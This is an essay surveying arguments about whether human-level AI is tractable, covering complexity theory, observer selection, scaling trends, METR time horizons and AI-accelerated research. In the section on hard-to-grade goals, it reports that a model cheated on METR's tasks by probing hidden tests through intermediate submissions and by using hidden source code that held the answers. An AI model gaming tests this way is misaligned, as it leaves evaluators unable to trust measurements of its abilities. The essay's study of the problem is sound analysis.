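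*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and argues that complexity theory sets no practical limits on AI, because its results mainly concern exact and fully general solutions to ever larger problems. This is too sweeping, since some problems are hard to solve even approximately unless P = NP, and cryptographers rely on problems that seem hard in typical cases too. The Ingenia theorem itself covers randomized methods that succeed only slightly more often than guesswork, and its weakness is instead the choice of examples.

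If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem, but the running time might still grow more slowly than exponentially, for example like n^(log₂ n). To get from NP-hardness to exponential time, researchers used an additional assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A method from 1985 had reduced the work for 3-SAT with n variables from about 2^n steps to about 1.62^n. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to 8 × 10^20, but the growth is still exponential.

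The hypothesis turned out to be false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, and quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof. For any positive number ε, however small, the proof provides an algorithm that takes about 2^(εn) steps, where n is the number of variables, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. If ε is 0.01, the exponential part doubles with every 100 additional variables. But the polynomial depends on ε and can be enormous.

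The result has no practical use so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated at what size OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every possibility. The better of its two versions is still an exhaustive search whenever the problem has fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no problem that fits into any computer's memory is large enough to benefit. (The calculation does not cover Anthropic's algorithm.)

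The refutation has a limited effect on the Ingenia theorem, because the proof assumes only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, and P versus NP is still open. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by specialists in the field, predicted in June that neither people nor machines would settle P versus NP within the writer's lifetime. The refutation does mean that nobody can now infer from NP-hardness alone that the time or data needed to build a human-like system must grow exponentially. Growth like n^(log₂ n) could still put large problems out of reach, as the table above shows, but someone would have to prove that such growth applies to human behaviour, and at what sizes.

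### The cost of designing intelligence from scratch

Engineers might try to design an intelligent program without learning from people. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum essay by the pseudonymous Squark, conjectures that this too is intractable. Squark scores programs by their intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do, but with limits on computing time. Designing an intelligent machine then means searching for a program with a high score, and the conjecture is that the work required grows exponentially with the program's length. The finished program could run quickly, unlike AIXItl, which searches through programs at every decision.

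Squark uses Levin complexity to measure how hard it is to produce a program. The Levin complexity of a program's text is the lowest total, across all generators that print it, of the generator's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For example, a text that a 1,000-bit generator prints after 2^200 steps has a Levin complexity of at most 1,200. Squark guesses that intelligent programs have high Levin complexity, which would mean that generating one takes either a long generator or a very long running time.

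The evidence that finding the program is computationally intractable consists of analogies. A general intelligence resembles an NP-hard problem in that its solution can be applied to everything else. A time-limited version of Solomonoff's predictor is extremely slow, but a fast method for NP-hard problems would make it manageable. Squark admits that the first analogy is "rather vague" and presents the conclusion as a conjecture.

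Several commenters on the essay replied that engineers need a good program, not the best one, and that simple shortcuts often come close to the best solution of an NP-hard problem. Squark mostly agreed, and conceded that human-level intelligence might be feasible even if the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, since nobody knows how large the problem is at that level. The conjecture therefore has little bearing on whether people can build human-level AI.

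Another objection is that Levin complexity barely reflects the difficulty of searching, which is what the conjecture is about, because it counts only the logarithm of running time. No computer could finish a search of 2^100 steps, but such a search adds only 100 to the total, while a few kilobytes of program text add tens of thousands. A designer could even hide the search by producing a program that begins by searching for a better version of itself. Squark answered that such a program would score badly for intelligence because it would take so long to start.

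A third commenter argued that the measure rates some very hard problems as easy. A good cipher with a short key produces a stream of bits with low Levin complexity, yet nobody expects any efficient program to predict the stream without the key. Squark replied that problems no program can solve do not affect the ranking of programs. This reply defends the measure as a way to rank programs, but it does not show that high-scoring programs are hard to find.

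### Evolution and observer selection

Evolution produced human brains with limited resources and no designer, which seems to refute the conjecture that producing intelligence is intractable. In his survey, Guerzhoy presents this as a dilemma for anyone who believes that the human mind is physical and that producing it is intractable unless P = NP. Such a person must accept either that P = NP or that human intelligence arose through an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. One can also avoid the dilemma by giving up the belief in intractability, which nobody has proved.

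Squark accepts that evolution produced intelligence by accident and explains this by observer selection. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^30, and that the universe contains far more planets than that. Intelligent beings will then exist somewhere, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet. Its success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that success was likely.

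In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found that the strength of this appeal to observer selection depends on a disputed question about how people should reason from their own existence. The appeal fails under one rule, the self-indication assumption, by which people should favour theories that imply more observers like themselves. If intelligence evolved on one planet in a thousand, there would be 10^27 times as many civilisations as if it evolved on one in 10^30, so people should favour the first theory by that factor.

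Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. In a large enough universe, both theories guarantee that some observers exist, so under this rule human existence favours neither. Choosing between them requires evidence undistorted by observer selection.

Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, however unlikely that was, but they need not find intelligent octopuses. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses, so evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to get that far. Getting from such animals to humans could still have required an unlikely step.

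Timing also provides evidence. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps before its planet becomes uninhabitable, then on planets where it succeeds, the steps will tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available time. By Squark's figures, the Earth has 0.6 billion years left before trees disappear and 1.1 billion before the oceans do. It would be odd for several such steps to fall within the few million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Squark therefore proposes that a single "hard" component of intelligence appeared by luck, and ordinary selection then quickly improved an "easy" component that worked with it. This fits the timing, but nobody has identified the two components. Squark later called the essay's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

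Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection from observer selection can be answered either completely or in part, depending on which rule is correct. Evolution therefore remains evidence that a limited search can find human-level intelligence, though weaker than it first appears. Evolution is less relevant to AI-by-Learning, because it never had to match behaviour specified in advance. A child's upbringing is a closer comparison. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a modest number of examples, starting with the inductive bias in their genes.

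### What the systems of 2026 refute

Van Rooij and colleagues write about "human-like" and "human-level" systems as if the same proof covered both. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be*, complain that people similarly confuse intelligence with other human traits. The evidence from current systems is much stronger for human-level performance than for human likeness.

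Machines have reached a human level in mathematics and in some respects passed it. Squark gave proving theorems as an example of the creative work at which narrow AI fails, and expected that building superhuman intelligence would require reverse-engineering the brain. An OpenAI model has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its makers did not copy a brain. This counts against Squark's expectation, but it does not strictly refute the conjecture about designing intelligence from scratch, because language models learn from text written by people, whose intelligence evolved. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but only to play board games.

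A training program that rewards correct mathematical proofs does not require them to resemble a human mathematician's. Even a valid argument showing that nobody can learn human behaviour would therefore not rule out reaching human-level performance this way.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems fail even the low standard of human likeness in their formula, but this is false for written text. After reading a long passage, a language model predicts what people write next far better than guessing would. At 17 bits per token, a passage of 1,000 tokens is a situation of 17,000 bits, so this is not a toy problem. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite test can refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect failure at the sizes people deal with.

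They also write that such systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". There are 2^n situations of n bits, so a system that is right in 99 percent of them is still wrong in exponentially many.

None of this shows that current models are human-like in general. Van Rooij and colleagues cite careful tests in which models differed from people in understanding language and recognising speech. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about present models. But good performance doesn't show that a model is human-like either, since a system can solve a problem correctly and still make mistakes that no person would make. Van Rooij and colleagues treat every apparent likeness as a sign that the testing was too lenient. That would be reasonable if they had proved that likeness is unattainable, but without that proof each case needs its own test.

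Some human behaviour will remain unpredictable however capable machines become. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, no machine could predict the encrypted text, however much it was trained, and neither could another person.

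## What the distinction implies for the speed of AI progress

Nobody has shown that finding a program for human-level intelligence is intractable, so it makes sense to ask how quickly people will get there and how much warning they will have. Salamon and colleagues argued in 2010 that the answer depends on the intelligibility of intelligence, meaning how far efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles and not from many special-case solutions. If intelligence is highly intelligible, they expected the following:

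- Human-level AI will come from a conceptual breakthrough, and therefore without much warning.
- Discoveries about the brain will let engineers build brain-inspired AI before anyone can simulate a whole brain.
- AI systems that surpass people will be much better than people at designing AI, so growth beyond the human level may be rather sudden.
- People may understand intelligence well enough to design transparent systems and show that they are safe.

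They expected that if intelligence is mostly a collection of tricks, progress would be gradual, the technology would be a black box, designs would copy the brain's shortcuts, and the systems would be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

They thought the evidence weakly favoured high intelligibility and called it "extremely preliminary". Some of it came from human culture. Simple innovations like the scientific method and market economics made whole communities more capable, but so did a long series of special inventions such as potato farming, plastics and Arabic numerals.

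AI development since then has fit neither set of expectations. Current AI comes from a fairly simple recipe, as in the high-intelligibility case, but the results are black boxes and depend on huge amounts of hardware. Salamon and colleagues treated an AI's design as a single thing, either intelligible or not. In today's systems, a programmer can understand the learning procedure but not the weights it produces, so a short learning procedure doesn't guarantee the transparency they hoped for.

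### Three patterns of progress

The speed of progress depends on what people still have to supply. If they have to write out the target behaviour, progress is only as fast as their work. Cyc's writers produced about 15,000 assertions per person-year, so an observer could count the assertions, estimate how many were missing and extrapolate. Even then, capability could rise suddenly near the end if the pieces become useful only in combination. Lenat expected progress to speed up once Cyc had enough knowledge to read.

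If human-level AI depends on one missing idea, past progress doesn't show how close it is. In Yudkowsky's parable of the calculators, the machines can do one more sum each time someone types one in. On the day somebody discovers carrying, the machines can add numbers of any length. The day before, the record of progress would look the same as if the discovery were fifty years away.

If a known learning procedure is good enough, progress depends on computing power and data. A language model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls roughly according to the formula

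L = L₀ + a · C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computing used in training, L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes about 11 percent of the avoidable loss. Developers get steady improvement as long as they keep multiplying the computing. Individual abilities may still appear suddenly, as when the models trained on cellular automata abruptly did better once they worked through the intermediate rows.

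| What people still have to supply | What sets the pace | Shape of progress | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour, rule by rule | Expert labour | Slow and steady | Decades |
| One missing idea | Insight and luck | Flat, then a jump | None from past performance |
| Computing power and data for a known learning procedure | Investment, chips and available data | Steady while the inputs grow | Years, from the trend |

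These patterns can occur together. A new idea may increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, which would make the trend steeper without causing a jump.

### Forecasts of a breakthrough

McCarthy, as quoted by Salamon and colleagues, estimated that building a machine as intelligent as a person would take perhaps "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the project coming after the breakthroughs. On this view, scientists first find a compact theory comparable to relativity, and engineers then apply it at moderate expense. In practice, progress has depended less on such a theory and more on spending. The transformer was an important invention, but it is not a theory of intelligence. The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, and AI companies now spend several times that on data centres in a single year.

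In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the same question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mainly from its content, a vast stock of knowledge and small useful methods. He expected many groups to build and trade this content, so no group would suddenly pull far ahead. He admired Cyc and agreed with Lenat that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought architecture, the way a mind acquires and uses its content, matters far more. He pointed out that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had been enough to produce humans. He expected that a small team with the right design might create a system that improves itself and leaves everyone else behind within weeks or even hours.

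Language models need an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they absorb it from text, and adding it by hand did not work for Cyc. A single general architecture handles translation, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. The record so far favours Hanson on speed and on who would benefit, because progress has taken years and competing companies have stayed close together. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month.

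In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if software were the last missing requirement for human-level AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right program. If they found it when computers were 1,000 times as cheap as necessary, its owners could run 1,000 copies for the price of one, or perhaps one copy at 1,000 times the speed. A delay in finding the software would therefore make its arrival more abrupt. According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), a human-level system running 1,000 times as fast as a person could read a book with full comprehension in one second and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

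That kind of hardware surplus has not appeared, because developers train their models on as much computing power as they can afford. But training takes so much computing power that it leaves a surplus of chips when it ends. The model in the earlier example has 500 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per weight for each token, training it takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The trained model needs only about two operations per weight, or 10^12 operations, to produce a token, so the same amount of computing would produce 3 × 10^13 tokens. If a digital worker uses 100,000 tokens a day and training took three months, the training chips could run about three million such workers. (In practice there would be fewer, because chips are less efficient at producing text than at training.) Whoever trains the first model that can do some job can therefore put a large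 number of copies to work almost immediately.

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, still expected a breakthrough. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex uses and AI researchers have yet to find. He thinks language models will not lead to it. He expects that once someone finds it, getting from an unimpressive system to one that surpasses people would take very little further research and far less computing than today's models need.

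The steady progress of language models cannot rule out a simple core of intelligence that is still undiscovered, because an idea no one has had yet would not show up in the record of progress. The ferret experiments and the size of the genome are compatible with a simple core but do not show that there is one. But language models have weakened one reason for expecting such a core to be necessary, because each time they master a task that supposedly required it, there is less left for it to explain.

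### Limits to self-improvement

A sudden jump could also come from machines that improve themselves. Hall describes a widespread belief among AI researchers that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy". The belief rested on decades of disappointment with learning programs, including Lenat's early AM and Eurisko, that began well and then stopped making progress.

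The theoretical argument for this belief concerns a learning system's assumptions, or inductive bias. A system that learns quickly from little data has to make strong assumptions, which help on some problems and mislead it on others. With weaker assumptions it can learn more kinds of things but needs far more data or computation. So any learning system fast enough to be useful must be limited in scope.

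Hall replied that a community can escape this limit even if its members cannot. Individual scientists often fail to solve a problem because they have the wrong bias for it, but others approach it differently, and eventually someone's bias fits. He saw no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn, and concluded that a community of human-level machine researchers would have none either. He also cited evolution, which should have stopped at single-celled life if every search through possible designs eventually stalled.

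Language models partly confirm the trade-off. The transformer architecture builds in only weak assumptions about its data and can learn from text, pictures or game moves, but it needs far more words than any child hears.

Hall expected self-improvement to be slow for practical reasons. When he wrote, only the world's top ten or so supercomputers had human-level hardware. People need about a decade to become expert in a field, and turning even a complete theory of mind into software would take years. Unlimited feedback could begin only once there was a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists. Copying removes some of these delays, since one trained model can become a million experts without each studying for ten years. But the machines must still become good enough at research first.

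His forecast about jobs was wrong. He wrote that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of AI's least developed fields. A colleague, Lou Steinberg, had told him the field was stuck because a machine needs arbitrary knowledge about the world to understand a description much simpler than the program it describes. Language models acquired much of that knowledge from text. They could then be trained on programming tasks with automatic tests, and programming became one of the first skilled jobs they did well.

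### The trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how fast AI agents are improving. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run a model on the tasks and fit an S-shaped curve to its results. In the usual form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

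P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, P is 50 percent, so h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 27 hours and β is 0.87, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. The first three rows of the table come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

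| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| As of November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, measured on a new, harder set of tasks.

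This looks like steady growth driven by inputs, with at least one idea that made the trend steeper. The idea was to train language models by reinforcement learning on many tasks that a program can grade. Greenblatt had thought this might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Instead he saw somewhat faster progress without "any very large jumps", even though several training runs had been much larger than GPT-4's.

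Forecasters have disagreed about whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up such a large share of developers' computing budgets that they could no longer scale it up faster than everything else. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of December. By March she thought this much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR measured it on different tasks.

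The exact horizons are uncertain. According to METR (2026), the January version had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. The 12-hour estimate that impressed Cotra could have been anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, even the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled testers, a possible bias that remained untested.

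### Goals that are hard to grade

METR's horizons apply mainly to tasks that a program can check. Karpathy argued in 2025 that the ability to check results explains where AI advances fastest. He wrote that learned models automate what people can check, whereas ordinary software automates what they can specify. Reinforcement learning works well when the model can restart a task, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions.

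A test is a specification too, since it determines what counts as success. Karpathy's claim therefore means that people no longer have to specify the behaviour but still have to specify the test. Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell applies to tests as well. An experienced scientist can often recognise a promising research question but cannot write down what makes it promising.

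People call a goal "hard to grade" for different reasons. A trial of a new drug has a clear test, and so a specification in the strict sense, but running it is expensive and takes years. Tests for a computer program take seconds but may miss some errors. Nobody has a complete written test for an essay on ethics or the choice of a research direction, and competent judges disagree about them, so these goals lack a specification in the strict sense.

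Slow grading alone can be a serious obstacle. Suppose training requires 10,000 graded attempts. If one computer grades each attempt in a minute, it finishes in a week. If an expert needs an hour for each, grading takes about five person-years, and developers need new grades whenever the model improves.

An incomplete test is worse, because training can teach the model to repeat mistakes that the test misses. For example, a model might make 1,000 attempts at a difficult task, of which one is correct and ten others are wrong but pass the test. Training would then reinforce all eleven.

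Models find such gaps. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts to cheat. So even for software, the tests did not fully specify what the testers wanted.

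Developers can also specify a goal by example, using collections of human judgements. LMCA, for example, contains over a thousand conceptual arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, with ratings. Researchers can use it to measure how well a model's ratings agree with people's, although it includes no definition of a good argument.

### AI agents as AI researchers

AI research is a good place to look for the effects of hard-to-grade goals because it includes both work that can be scored numerically, such as speeding up a training program, and work that can't, such as deciding what to study next.

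METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgement. One was to design a new test for AI models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. On coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested.

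METR (2026) had seen a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model was run on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no previous public model had solved. But in a more open-ended research task, where it had to set part of its own goal, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' daily work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A November sequel with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents completed their assignments without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’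 Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the percentages in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from drawing a METR-style curve through those percentages.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Task length with 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
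| Task length with 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed half the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time hardly changed. These estimates are uncertain, because two points are too few to fit a curve reliably and the lengths for 80 percent lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

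*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws attention to this lack of reliability. It compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with a projection of METR's measure based on models' scores on many other tests. For 80 percent success, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Both estimates are close to the 16 minutes in the table.

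The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the projection is higher than what METR has measured. METR's 27 hours is for 50 percent success. On the curve in the earlier example, 80 percent success would correspond to about five and a half hours. That is still 27 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, a very large gap between tests and real work.

Poor specifications may account for part of it. People who write test tasks make sure the instructions are complete and a solution exists. A busy researcher may leave out something a colleague would know, or ask for something impossible. If a fifth of all assignments are impossible or hopelessly unclear, no agent can succeed on more than 80 percent of them, however short they are. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

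Even a complete specification doesn't guarantee that an agent will find a good idea. A search can succeed when each attempt takes little enough compute, as when a program discovered a learning rule by training many agents on Atari games. But an experiment with a language model takes far more compute than training an agent on a video game, which limits how many ideas an agent can try.

### Data, computing power and task length

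Uneven progress has possible causes other than the difficulty of grading. The Web contains an enormous amount of code and worked mathematics, but very few records of how scientists chose between research projects. Scientists publish the projects they chose and rarely write about the ones they rejected. A model might lack judgement because it has seen few examples of it.

Developers also decide where to spend their computing power. The research group Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. These subjects are easy to grade, but companies have also deliberately targeted them. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models solve its unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, and a program grades the answers. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated on work without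 outside tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. If it is right, easy grading speeds up progress only where developers make use of it.

OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work do not depend clearly on how hard the work is to grade either. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of assignments to write the code that runs finished models for users. Such code is fairly easy to test for correct output and speed. The low rate may be due more to the length of the tasks or the complexity of the company's software.

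A task can also seem hard to grade when it is really just long. A three-month project gives no complete result until the three months are over, even if that result is a single number. For this reason, Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that checkability is a matter of degree. He writes that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but take longer. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks and is improving at nearly all of them, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. In his view, AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but probably still fast.

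Todd is right that being worse at something is different from not improving at it. The change in results on METR's test-design task within a year and the increase in OpenAI's success rates both support him. The evidence doesn't yet show how fast AI is improving, because without an agreed scale, nobody can say whether going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" is half or a tenth of the way to expert judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The lack of a specification therefore makes progress harder to measure as well as harder to train for.

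### AI that speeds up its own development

These differences matter most if AI systems take over AI research, because the speed of progress would then depend on the systems themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings on how far this has gone at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. It adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

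METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It did judge the model a substantial step above an earlier one on checkable tasks, mainly because of its performance in a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

Whether the acceleration reinforces itself depends on a chain of three effects that Davidson (2026) describes in *Updates from METR report*: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. If each improvement leads, through this chain, to another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. If each leads to one that is 10 percent larger, the improvements keep growing until something changes.

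Davidson thinks the second step is the most doubtful, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. A doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of computing power counts against the strongest versions of this objection, but a shortage could still develop later. Researchers may also be able to judge some methods only in very large training runs. Salamon and colleagues mention that thinking harder might not help with some processes, because running them may be the fastest way to predict the outcome. OpenAI's researchers seem to value computing power highly. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the coding agents, but only 30 percent of its computing power.

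Work that is hard to grade could similarly limit the chain. If AI does 70 percent of research work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, a project takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its former time, making research 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research could be at most 3.3 times as fast. Once AI could do all but 5 percent of the work, the limit would rise to 20 times. The pace would then depend largely on whether people could shorten that last 5 percent, for example by choosing research directions less carefully.
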